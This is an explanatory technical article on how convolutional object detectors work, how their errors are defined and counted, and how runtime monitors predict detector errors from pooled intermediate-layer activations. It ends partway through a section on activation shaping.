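# Explaining the errors of convolutional object detectors from intermediate-layer activations

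## How a convolutional detector works and how its errors are counted

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and labelling it. A detector for street scenes might have the classes "person", "car" and "bicycle", and treat everything else, such as trees and lampposts, as background. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a detection, which consists of a rectangular box, a class label and a confidence score. Driver assistance, robotics and surveillance systems depend on detectors, and they work less well when the detector misses a pedestrian or reports one who is not there.

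Most detectors of the past decade use convolutional neural networks, which transform an image through a long series of layers. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) made the case for these networks with R-CNN, a detector that beat the previous best accuracy on a standard benchmark by more than 30 percent in relative terms. Each layer computes numbers, called activations, which engineers can record while the network runs. Some pattern in the activations may be more common when the detector errs than when it is right, and may even help to show what went wrong. Whether it does depends on where in the detector the activations arise and on what counts as an error.

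### From pixels to feature maps

Many detectors first enlarge an image until its shorter side measures 800 pixels. A street photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, enlarged this way and slightly padded, enters the network at 1,088 by 800. A pedestrian in the enlarged photograph might fill a box 60 pixels wide and 150 tall.

The basic operation is convolution. A filter is a small block of weights, often three by three for each input channel. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and usually sets negative sums to zero. In the notation of Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, slightly shortened, the activation of filter *o* at position (*i*, *j*) is

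$$c_{i,j,o} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{h,w,u} \theta_{h,w,u,o}\; f_{ri+h,\;rj+w,\;u}\Big)$$

where *f* is the input, *u* runs over its channels, *h* and *w* run over the filter's height and width, θ holds the weights, and *r* is the stride, the number of steps the filter moves at a time. One filter that slides across the whole image yields one grid of activations, a feature map. A layer with 256 filters yields 256 such maps, or channels.

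The backbone is the part of the detector that turns pixels into feature maps. Designers usually take it from an image classifier, a network that assigns one label to a whole picture. A common choice is ResNet, whose four main stages have total strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. For the street image, these stages produce grids of 272 by 200, 136 by 100, 68 by 50 and 34 by 25 cells. The pedestrian covers about 15 by 38 cells of the finest grid and about 2 by 5 of the coarsest.

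### Pooling and strided convolution

Older backbones shrank their grids by pooling, which replaces several neighbouring activations of one feature map with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest and average pooling takes the mean, so a block containing 1, 3, 0 and 8 becomes 8 or 3. Springenberg and colleagues write the general operation as

$$s_{i,j,u} = \Big(\sum_{h,w} |f_{ri+h,\;rj+w,\;u}|^{p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

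which turns into max pooling as *p* grows without limit. The sum does not run over *u*: pooling treats every channel separately, whereas convolution mixes them.

Global average pooling takes the mean of each feature map. It reduces the 850 activations of a 34 by 25 map to one number and a layer's output to a list with one number per channel, losing the information about where in the image anything was. Classifiers use it just before they assign a label. Region-of-interest (RoI) pooling works on the part of the feature maps under one candidate box. It divides that part into a fixed grid, commonly seven by seven, and keeps the maximum in each cell, so boxes of every size yield the same number of values.

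Springenberg and colleagues found that small image classifiers can do without pooling layers in the backbone. Their largest base model misclassified 9.74 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. When they deleted its max-pooling layers and increased the stride of the preceding convolutions, the error rose to 10.19 percent. When they instead replaced each pooling layer with a new convolution of stride two, the error was 9.08 percent. Because the new layers also added weights, they built a control that had extra convolutions and kept the pooling, and its error was 9.31 percent.

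Detectors have also largely replaced pooling with strided convolution. VGG-16, a backbone of the first Faster R-CNN detectors, has max pooling between its blocks of convolutions. ResNet keeps one max-pooling layer near the input and otherwise shrinks its feature maps with strided convolution, as do the YOLO detectors from YOLOv5 to YOLO26. YOLOv5 still pools in its SPPF block, which *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) lists among its parts, but that pooling has a stride of one and doesn't shrink the map. Because recent detectors have few pooling layers to study, researchers usually record the output of a convolutional stage and pool it afterwards.

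### The feature pyramid

Fine grids locate things precisely, but the early layers that produce them respond to simple features such as edges. Coarse grids carry richer information about what is present, but their cells are so large that a distant pedestrian may fall within one. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) combines the two. Its network doubles the width and height of the coarsest map by repeating values. A one-by-one convolution brings the next finer backbone map to 256 channels, and the network adds the two maps together. It repeats these steps on each sum until it reaches the finest level. Finally, a three-by-three convolution smooths each sum.

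The result is four maps, P2 to P5, at the original resolutions, each with information from the deeper layers mixed in. Among the 1,000 best candidate boxes per image, average recall (the share of real objects that some candidate covers, averaged over several degrees of overlap) was 8.0 points higher than with a detector that used a single map. Small objects gained most, with an increase of 12.9 points.

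### Candidate boxes, class scores and duplicates

R-CNN cut about 2,000 candidate regions out of each image and ran the network on every one, which took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor. *Fast R-CNN* (2015) ran the convolutions once for the whole image, used RoI pooling to extract each region's activations, and was 213 times faster at test time. The candidate regions still came from a separate, slow program until *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) moved that step into the network.

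The region proposal network slides a three-by-three window over the feature maps. Each position has nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network computes an objectness score, which estimates whether any object is there. It also computes four corrections to the box: two shifts, as fractions of the anchor's width and height, and the logarithms of two stretching factors. A typical map of 2,400 positions has about 21,600 anchors, and only the best-scoring ones go on to the second stage.

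In the pyramid version, a candidate of width *w* and height *h* goes to level

$$k = \lfloor 4 + \log_2(\sqrt{wh}/224) \rfloor$$

For the pedestrian, √(60 × 150) is about 95, so *k* is 2, the finest level. RoI pooling then yields 7 × 7 × 256 = 12,544 numbers, which two more layers reduce to 1,024. The detector's two heads, its output layers, use these to compute a score for each class and a final correction to the box.

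RetinaNet, introduced by Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, skips the selection and applies a classification head and a box head to every anchor on five pyramid levels. For a 640 by 480 image, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, counted 163,206 anchors in RetinaNet against 1,000 proposals in Faster R-CNN. The enlarged street image has the same number of anchors, since its five grids have 18,134 positions with nine anchors at each.

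Nearly all of those anchors lie on background, and their combined penalties used to outweigh those of the few anchors on objects during training. Lin, Goyal and colleagues multiplied each anchor's penalty by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. An easy anchor with *p* = 0.9 then counts a hundredth as much as before. With this change, one-stage detectors, which skip the proposal step, matched the accuracy of two-stage ones. Later designs such as YOLOv8 predict boxes directly from grid positions, without anchors.

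Detectors of any design tend to predict several boxes for the same pedestrian. Non-maximum suppression removes the extra ones. For each class, it sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the highest, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next remaining box. This works well only if the most confident box is also well placed. YOLO26, described in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this step by default because its training matches each object to a single prediction. Its accuracy is then 0.6 to 0.8 points lower than with the same model's alternative head, which uses suppression.

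### How far transformers have taken over

Transformers are networks that combine information from across the image using weights computed for each image. They were introduced to detection by DETR, which outputs a set of boxes directly, without anchors or suppression, and they now lead in accuracy. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the first real-time detector to pass 60 points on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The largest YOLO26 model scores 57.5, and Jocher and colleagues leave RF-DETR out of their comparison table. They call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. They work for the company that develops it, but the claim is plausible because standard convolutions run on almost any chip.

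The two kinds also overlap now. YOLO26 contains some attention layers, the characteristic part of a transformer, and many DETR-type detectors use a convolutional backbone. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, by Xia, Zhao and Chan, for example, uses a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone and, for contrast, a detector with a transformer backbone. In September 2026, *VisionHOPE* still used an older two-stage detector to compare convolutional and transformer backbones. Methods that read convolutional feature maps therefore still apply to much of the field, though not directly to RF-DETR, whose backbone is a transformer.

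### Counting errors

To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with boxes people have drawn around the objects. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose an object fills a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but shifted 40 pixels to one side. The boxes share 60 × 100 = 6,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,000 = 14,000, so the IoU is 6,000/14,000 ≈ 0.43.

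A detection is a true positive if it has the right class and its intersection over union with an object reaches a threshold, usually 0.5. The object must also not already be matched to a more confident detection. Any other detection is a false positive, including a second box on the same object. An object with no matching detection is a false negative, or missed object.

Under these rules, the box in the example counts as two errors, a false positive and a missed object, although it is roughly in the right place. A box shifted by 33 pixels would have counted as correct. The limit is smaller for narrow objects, so the pedestrian's box, which is 60 pixels wide, can be shifted sideways by only 20 pixels. A wrong label also counts as two errors, since a well-placed "bicycle" box on a person is both a false positive for bicycle and a missed person.

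Mean average precision (mAP) combines these counts into one score. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of objects found. For each class, an evaluator ranks the detections from most to least confident and plots precision against recall as each detection is added. The area under the curve is the average precision for that class. Suppose there are two pedestrians and three detections, which are right, wrong and right in that order. Precision is then 1 at half recall and 2/3 at full recall, which gives an area of about 0.83. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions over all classes.

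COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives considerably lower scores than a threshold of 0.5 alone. The largest YOLO26 scores 75.0 at 0.5, 62.7 at 0.75 and 57.5 on average. *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (2026) warns that software versions of the metric can differ from COCO's official results even when their names are similar. Robinson and colleagues measured 49.7 for a medium YOLO11 model with a published score of 51.5, and said the gap was probably due to a difference in how suppression was set up.

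mAP is also limited for studying single errors because it covers the whole range of confidence scores, whereas a detector in use discards boxes that score below a single cut-off. If a pedestrian's box scores 0.2, the pedestrian is missed at a cut-off of 0.25, but the box is a true positive at a cut-off of 0.1, even though the activations are identical.

An error monitor is a second model that uses the detector's activations to predict whether the detector has erred. A different score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures its performance. The monitor gives each case a number, higher for a more likely error, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher number than a randomly chosen correct case. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct cases score 0.6 and 0.2, the error scores higher in three of the four possible pairs,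 so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a monitor that scores every error higher than every correct case gets 1.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

Suppose the detector returns no box for the pedestrian, who is standing in the shadow of a parked van. A monitor takes the activations as input and outputs 0.9, indicating a probable error. The monitor is correct, and a car could slow down in response. But the monitor may have responded only to the darkness of the photograph, if dark photographs in its training data contained more missed objects. It could then reach a high AUROC without any information about why the detector missed this pedestrian.

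An explanation of a miss has to identify its cause. Miller and colleagues show misses with different causes. In one image the classifier classified an object as background, in another the region proposal network proposed no box for the object, and in a third a badly placed box suppressed a good one. The first two kinds of miss look the same in the output, since the object has no box in either case, and a monitor might well give both the same score, such as 0.9.

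An experimenter can test an explanation such as "the shadow hid the pedestrian" with an intervention, a deliberate change to the image or to an activation. In this case, the experimenter brightens the patch around the pedestrian, leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged and runs the detector again. If the detector now draws a box around the pedestrian, the darkness of that patch contributed to the miss. If it still misses the pedestrian, the shadow alone does not explain the error, though the monitor was still right that the detector had erred.

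## Deciding which error to explain and which component failed

The monitor's output of 0.9 for the photograph with the parked van applies to the whole photograph. It doesn't indicate that the detector missed the pedestrian, and it would be just as correct if the detector had found the pedestrian and missed a cyclist. Explaining the error therefore requires deciding first what counts as one error, and then which part of the detector to examine.

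### One detection, one object or one frame

A detection is the easiest unit to study because it has its own box, score and patch of the feature maps. But a study of detections leaves out missed objects, since they have no detection. Counting by object includes the misses but requires annotated images, which a monitor in a moving car doesn't have. Monitors for driving therefore usually give one score per frame (one camera image), and their designers need a rule that turns everything the detector did in that frame into a single label, "error" or "no error".

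One such rule, used by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) in *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, labels a frame an error if its mAP falls below 0.5. They had merged all object classes into two, vehicles and people. Suppose a frame contains ten vehicles and two people, and the detector finds everything except one person. The average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0.5 for people, so the mAP is 0.75 and the label is "no error". A detector that found both people but missed five vehicles would get the same score. One of their frames from KITTI, a collection of street images recorded in Karlsruhe, is labelled "no error" although the detector missed a cyclist, and they point out that such a miss could lead to a crash.

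Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, use a stricter label because averaging over classes can hide individual misses:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if some annotated object has no matching detection} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A frame is labelled an error if at least one object in it has no matching detection, where a match requires the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. This label doesn't count false positives, and it gives a missed parked car in the distance the same weight as a missed pedestrian directly ahead. It also depends on how many objects the frame contains. If a detector misses each object with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, a frame with one object is an error 10 percent of the time and a frame with twenty objects 88 percent of the time. A monitor could then predict the label well just by estimating the number of objects in the frame.

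In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) report results that show some sign of this effect in a detector that works on laser scans instead of photographs. As a simple baseline, they treated a low maximum confidence score as a sign of error, which gave an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. They suspect that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which makes at least one high score more likely. Their error label covers only a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to either side, and about 15 percent of the test frames counted as errors. As they acknowledge, the label still doesn't record where the miss occurred, or whether the detector left the object out or merely put its box too far away.

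With mAP labels, the results depend heavily on the threshold. In the 2024 study, Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor for YOLOv8 at four thresholds, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of US driving images. The missed-error rate is the share of error frames that the monitor failed to flag.

| mAP below which a frame is an error | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: missed-error rate | BDD100K: AUROC | BDD100K: missed-error rate |
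|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 6.5% | 0.86 | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 8.3% | 0.82 | 32.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 36.5% | 0.80 | 38.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 44.3% | 0.75 | 28.4% |

With the same detector and images, changing only the definition of an error took the monitor on KITTI from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues offer two reasons. A higher threshold adds frames with slighter errors, such as a missed object far down the road, and it also changes the proportion of error frames in the training data. Their experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and they had only about 1,500 KITTI frames to train on. Performance also declines on BDD100K, which has far more frames, but by less. The missed-error rate on BDD100K is lowest where the AUROC is worst, because it depends on the cut-off at which the monitor raises an alarm.

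Keser and Knoll also ran the 2024 monitoring method on Faster R-CNN with their own error label. Its AUROC was 0.77 on KITTI and 0.70 on BDD100K, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 in the original study. Each team trained its own detector, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the label. Still, an AUROC for an activation signature means little unless the reader knows which frames were counted as errors.

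### Missing annotations

All of these labels depend on the human annotations being correct. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators search the images of four benchmarks again, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. They found 63,348 objects in KITTI, up from 39,597 in the original annotations, and 51,487 in COCO's validation images, up from 36,781. Many of the new objects are very small or lie in regions that KITTI's annotators had marked as "don't care". A stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on, gives 961 missing objects in KITTI (2.4 percent of the original total) and 2,685 in COCO (7.3 percent).

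An object without an annotation distorts the error labels. If the detector finds it, the correct detection counts as a false positive, and if the detector misses it, the miss is not counted and the frame may be labelled "no error". In *TIDE*, Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020) examined one detector's 100 most confident background errors on COCO, which are detections where the annotations show no object. Bad annotations caused 50 of them, and 30 of the 100 most confident localization errors. Some were oversights, such as unmarked donuts, and others were judgement calls, such as whether a mannequin is a person. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) reports that background errors stay common while other errors decline as detectors improve, and treats this as a lasting weakness of detectors. However, some of those errors are probably correct detections of unannotated objects, and a better detector would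 find more of these objects.

The new annotations also changed detectors' overall scores. On KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues found that the mAP of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes its class names as text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because boxes that had counted as false positives now matched an object. The mAP of YOLOv8 fell from 74.7 to 26.7. YOLOv8 had been trained on the original annotations and had presumably learned to leave out the same kinds of object as the annotators. To explain one of its new misses, a researcher might have to look at the training labels rather than the image.

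Keser and Knoll show two KITTI frames in which their monitor predicted an error but the label was "no error". In one, the detector had found distant vehicles that were not annotated, and in the other, an unannotated bicycle. They suggest that such false alarms reveal gaps in the annotations, but their label counts only missed objects as errors, and the detector had found these. With complete annotations, the vehicles and the bicycle would have been true positives, and the alarms would still have been false unless the detector had missed some other unannotated object.

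### Six types of error in the output

A study of single objects or detections can sort the errors by type. TIDE, a toolbox by Bolya and colleagues, distinguishes six types using only the detector's output and the annotations. It finds the annotated object that a false positive overlaps most and compares the IoU with two thresholds, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Type | Definition | Example in the street photograph |
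|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | A "bicycle" box around the pedestrian |
| Localisation | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "person" box around the pedestrian's legs |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | A "bicycle" box around the legs |
| Duplicate | Right class, IoU of at least 0.5, but a more confident box already has the object | A second "person" box |
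| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | A "person" box on a lamppost |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for | No box near the pedestrian |

TIDE pairs the false positive and the miss that a badly shifted box produces, and records a single localisation error.

Bolya and colleagues measure how much each error type matters by correcting all errors of that type, recomputing the average precision and recording the gain, ΔAP = AP(corrected) − AP(original). Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, originally scored 61.7 on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Correcting missed objects would add 7.0 points, localisation errors 6.2, background errors 4.1, classification errors 3.3, errors in both classification and localisation 1.2, and duplicates 0.2. At a threshold of 0.9, the same boxes score only 12.0,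 and correcting localisation errors would add 55.1 points, making them the largest error type instead of missed objects.

Each correction starts from the original detections. An older tool from the makers of COCO applied the corrections one after another, which made the last ones look most important, because removing a given number of false positives raises precision more when few others remain. When Bolya and colleagues swapped the order of the classification and background corrections, background errors looked drastically less important. However, the gains from separate corrections don't sum to the gain from correcting everything at once. In the example, adding the separate gains to the original score of 61.7 gives only 83.7, while correcting everything at once gives 100.

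### Five ways to lose an object

TIDE describes errors in the detector's output. Miller and colleagues' algorithm uses the detector's intermediate boxes and scores to assign each missed object to one of five failure mechanisms. It counts a box as well placed if its IoU with the object is at least 0.5, and a class as recognised if its score is at least 0.3.

1. Take all boxes after the regressor, the head that corrects their position, and compare them with the missed object. If none is well placed, go to step 5.
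2. Check whether any well-placed box also has a sufficient score for the right class. If so, the detector had a correct detection, and non-maximum suppression deleted it in favour of a more confident box in a worse position. The mechanism is *classifier calibration*, because the classifier gave the better box the lower score.
3. If not, check whether any well-placed box has a sufficient score for a wrong class. If so, the mechanism is *interclass classification*.
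4. If no class reaches 0.3 in any well-placed box, the mechanism is *background classification*.
5. Compare the object with the candidate boxes as they were before the regressor changed them. If one was well placed, the regressor moved it away, and the mechanism is *regressor*. If none was, the mechanism is *proposal process*.

Step 4 collects the remaining errors. A well-placed box that scores 0.28 for "person", 0.27 for "bicycle" and 0.25 for background would end up there, although its scores are nearly tied and do not favour background. With a cut-off of 0.25 instead of 0.3, the same box could have been a correct detection. The size of this category therefore depends partly on the cut-off.

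On COCO, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8 percent of 36,335 objects and RetinaNet 32.7 percent. Miller and colleagues divided the misses as follows:

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The three classifier mechanisms account for 77.5 percent of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 94 percent in RetinaNet. RetinaNet's share is higher partly because it has no proposal network that could discard an object, so a proposal failure occurs only if none of its anchors fits the object.

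These figures also show why the name "localisation error" is misleading. When Miller and colleagues applied TIDE to the same misses, 41.6 percent of those in Faster R-CNN and 39.5 percent of those in RetinaNet involved poor localisation, with or without a wrong class. The regressor and the proposal process together caused only 22.5 and 6.0 percent of all misses. Even if all of these appeared as localisation errors, the classifier must have caused the remaining 19.1 and 33.5 points. Typically, the detector produces a good box around the pedestrian and another that covers only the legs. The classifier scores the second box higher, suppression removes the first, and the output looks as if the detector couldn't place the box. A researcher who relied on the TIDE label would examine the activations of the regression head, although the error arose in the classification head.

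TIDE's "missed" type, which covers about half of the misses in both detectors, creates the reverse confusion by grouping proposal failures with objects classified as background.

### Other kinds of image

The proportions vary with the objects and the images. Miller, Goode and colleagues (2022), in *Why Object Detectors Fail*, applied the algorithm to five datasets and found that proposal and regressor failures mostly affect small objects. Large objects are more often assigned the wrong class, perhaps because their boxes overlap other objects, such as the cups and chairs in the box of a table. The proportions also differ between classes. Faster R-CNN's missed benches were mostly proposal failures and its missed sheep were mostly confused with another class, whereas RetinaNet took most of its missed sheep for background.

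In the original study, Miller and colleagues compared COCO with two sets of images from robots. In the first set, a person turned books, bottles and cups to unusual angles in front of a humanoid robot. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5 percent of these objects and RetinaNet missed 48.5 percent, and the share of interclass confusion was 44 and 55 percentage points higher, respectively, than on COCO. The second set came from robots exploring underground tunnels, where background classification caused 82.8 percent of the misses in Faster R-CNN and 94.6 percent in RetinaNet. Miller and colleagues conclude that failures on benchmarks poorly predict failures on robots.

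The numbers support a narrower conclusion. For the tunnels, the team used detectors trained on about 28,000 of its own images, with different object classes, so the camera wasn't the only thing that changed. The confusion between classes may have more to do with the viewing angle than with the robot. ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in odd positions, wasn't recorded by a robot but also departed from the usual pattern in the five-dataset study. Miller and colleagues suggest that its unusual rotations led to more confusion between classes. Results also vary among ordinary photographs. On a set of dark images from the internet, which the original study describes as fairly consistent with COCO, the share of proposal failures in Faster R-CNN was 7.1 percent instead of 20.0 percent.

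### Whether the backbone can be at fault

None of the five mechanisms involves the backbone. Miller and colleagues leave it out because it doesn't locate or classify objects itself, and because researchers generally accept that backbones trained on image classification extract good general features. This is a large assumption for an explanation based on activations. If the van's shadow left the feature maps with almost no information about the pedestrian for the classifier to use, the algorithm would still record background classification or a proposal failure.

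Some evidence supports the assumption. When Faster R-CNN misses an object by classifying it as background, its proposal network has placed a candidate box on that object. The proposal network uses the same feature maps as the classifier, so the maps must contain at least some sign that something is there. But with 1,000 proposals per image, that sign can be weak and may not be enough to distinguish a person from a post. RetinaNet doesn't provide this evidence because it keeps all its anchors.

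Miller and colleagues also tested Faster R-CNN with different backbones. Its miss rate on COCO was 30.0 percent with ResNet-50, 28.2 percent with the larger ResNet-101 and 27.6 percent with the related ResNeXt-101. (Their main experiment gives 28.8 percent for ResNet-50.) The shares of the five mechanisms changed by less than two points on COCO and less than four on the dark images. The researchers infer that the mechanisms depend mostly on the detector's architecture or training. That may be right, but the result doesn't rule out the backbone as a source of errors. The three networks are closely related, and an algorithm without a category for backbone failures would assign such failures to the other categories whichever backbone was used.

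Other work suggests that recognition, including the backbone's part in it, limits detectors. Borji and Iranmanesh (2019), in *Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, trained the best available image classifier on the contents of annotated boxes and had it label the true boxes in test images, so it did not have to locate the objects. Classification remained the main bottleneck, especially for small objects. A follow-up, *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020), reports that the resulting upper bound on COCO is 78.2 percent and proposes giving the true boxes to the detector itself and recording its decisions. That would separate recognition from the proposal process, but not the backbone from the classifier. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructed images from successive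 processing stages of the transformer detector DETR. Objects that the detector missed faded gradually from one stage to the next, which is hard to explain by the failure of a single component.

The share of errors attributed to each mechanism can stay the same while the detector misses different objects, which further weakens it as evidence. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) compares two detectors object by object. It matches both sets of detections to the same annotations and sorts the objects by whether both detectors, only the first, only the second, or neither found them. It also gives each missed object a TIDE error type where one applies. For the objects that both detectors missed, a table of the first detector's error types against the second's shows whether the two failed in the same way.

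The first experiment compared two Mask R-CNN detectors, one with a convolutional backbone (ConvNeXt-v2) and one with a transformer backbone (ViTDet). The convolutional version found considerably more objects overall, but the transformer version found some that the convolutional one missed. Changing the backbone can therefore change which objects a detector misses, even if the overall pattern of failures stays the same. The misses could still come from the heads rather than the backbone, because the heads were trained separately on each backbone's features. Two training runs of the same detector would also disagree about some objects, and comparing such runs would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

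The method handles only two detectors at a time, and because it starts from annotated objects, it can't compare background errors or duplicates. For work on activations, it is mainly useful for supplying pairs in which one detector found an object and the other missed it in the same image. But the activations of two different networks are hard to compare directly, since channel 17 in one has no counterpart in the other. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Theodoridis and colleagues ran a single detector on COCO's images twice, once unchanged and once with random noise added. The weights were identical, so any difference in the activations came from the noise. The detector lost many objects in the noisy images, but it also found some that it had missed in the clean ones, a result they describe as unexpected.

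## Recording activations and pooling them into a comparable form

A detector normally discards a layer's activations once later layers have used them, so researchers must save them to compare the activations on a clean image and a noisy one. Neural network libraries provide forward hooks for this. A hook is a small function that a researcher attaches to a layer, and the library runs it each time the layer computes its output. The hook copies the output without changing the detector's weights or detections. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues attached three hooks to the laser-scan detector they monitored and never retrained it.

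The researcher then runs the detector on annotated images and stores each image's activations with its error label. The images should come from outside the training data, since a detector makes fewer errors on images it was trained on. Keser and Knoll fine-tuned their detectors on one part of each dataset, froze the weights and recorded activations on another part.

The position of the hook also matters, because once a layer has set its negative sums to zero, a sum of −0.1 looks the same as a sum of −5. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of monitoring methods, describes one that reads the sums before this step. It selects units whose sums always have the same sign for a given class, sets a bound for each, and raises an alarm if too many units exceed their bounds.

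A hook on a convolutional layer yields a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels. For the enlarged street photograph, the four stages of a ResNet-50 backbone produce the following blocks:

| Stage | Grid | Channels | Activations | Cells covering the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 × 200 | 256 | 13.9 million | about 15 × 38 |
| 2 | 136 × 100 | 512 | 7.0 million | about 8 × 19 |
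| 3 | 68 × 50 | 1,024 | 3.5 million | about 4 × 9 |
| 4 | 34 × 25 | 2,048 | 1.7 million | about 2 × 5 |

That is 26 million numbers for one photograph, far too many for a monitor that learns from a small dataset such as KITTI. Photographs of different sizes also produce blocks of different sizes, which a researcher can't compare number by number. Even when the sizes match, a pedestrian standing a little further to the left activates different cells. Pooling solves all three problems, but every pooling method discards some information.

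### Mean, maximum and standard deviation

The most common approach reduces each feature map to a few statistics. If $A_{i,j,c}$ is the activation of channel *c* at row *i* and column *j* of a grid with height *H* and width *W*, the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the channel are

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{i,j,c}, \qquad m_c = \max_{i,j} A_{i,j,c}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{i,j,c}-\mu_c\right)^2}$$

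Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, computed all three for the last convolutional layer of the backbone and joined them into one list. With ResNet-50, the list has 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 numbers, regardless of image size.

Three maps of 10 by 10 cells show what these statistics preserve. Map (a) has an activation of 4 in six cells and 0 elsewhere, map (b) has a 4 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, and map (c) has 0.24 in every cell.

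| Map | Mean | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 4 in six cells | 0.24 | 4 | 0.95 |
| (b) 4 in one cell | 0.04 | 4 | 0.40 |
| (c) 0.24 everywhere | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

For map (a), the mean of the squared activations is 6 × 16/100 = 0.96. Subtracting the squared mean, 0.0576, leaves 0.9024, whose square root is 0.95.

The mean is the same for (a) and (c), although (a) has a strong local response and (c) a faint one across the whole image. The maximum is the same for (a) and (b), so it doesn't distinguish a response the size of an object from a single stray cell. The standard deviation differs in all three cases. But none of the three statistics depends on where the activation was. The six cells of map (a) could lie together in the middle of the road or be scattered along the edge of the image, and all three numbers would stay the same.

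In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues add the 5th and 95th percentiles of each channel to each layer's list. The 95th percentile is 4 for map (a), 0 for (b) and 0.24 for (c), so it distinguishes a response in several cells from a response in one, but it doesn't record position either. They then divide each layer's list by its length as a vector, so that a layer with large activations doesn't dominate the others. As a result, if a change in the image halved every activation in a layer, the normalised list would stay the same.

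### Averaging across channels

A monitor that needs to know where something happened can average over the channels instead:

$$\bar{A}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} A_{i,j,c}$$

where *C* is the number of channels. The result is a single map with the layer's original height and width. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020), in *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, did this for several layers of the backbone. They stacked each layer's maps from ten successive frames and used a second convolutional network to combine the stacks, from the finest layer to the coarsest.

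Cross-channel averaging preserves position but loses which channel responded. Suppose the three example maps are the channels of one layer. A cell with 4 in channel (a), 0 in (b) and 0.24 in (c) has an average of 1.41, and swapping the values in (a) and (b) gives the same average. If channel (a) responded to legs and channel (b) to tree trunks, the averaged map would show that something was there but not which of the two. Averaging also dilutes the response of any one channel. In a layer with 2,048 channels, an activation of 4 in a single channel raises the average by only 0.002.

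Taking the maximum across channels avoids this dilution. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) used it to find regions where a traffic-sign detector had responded strongly without reporting a sign. *Sparse Activation Maps for Interpreting 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues) used a weighted average, weighting each channel by the mean of the weights that connect it to a class, such as "car". The resulting map keeps some information about the channels, but only what is relevant to that class.

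### Activation shaping

Activation shaping simplifies the block without reducing its size. It sets all but the largest activations to zero:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } x_i \ge t_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_p$ is the *p*-th percentile of all the activations in the sample. With *p* = 90, roughly a tenth of them survive. If the threshold for a layer comes to 1, pruning clears map (c) and leaves (a) and (b) unchanged, so the means of (a) and (c) are no longer equal.

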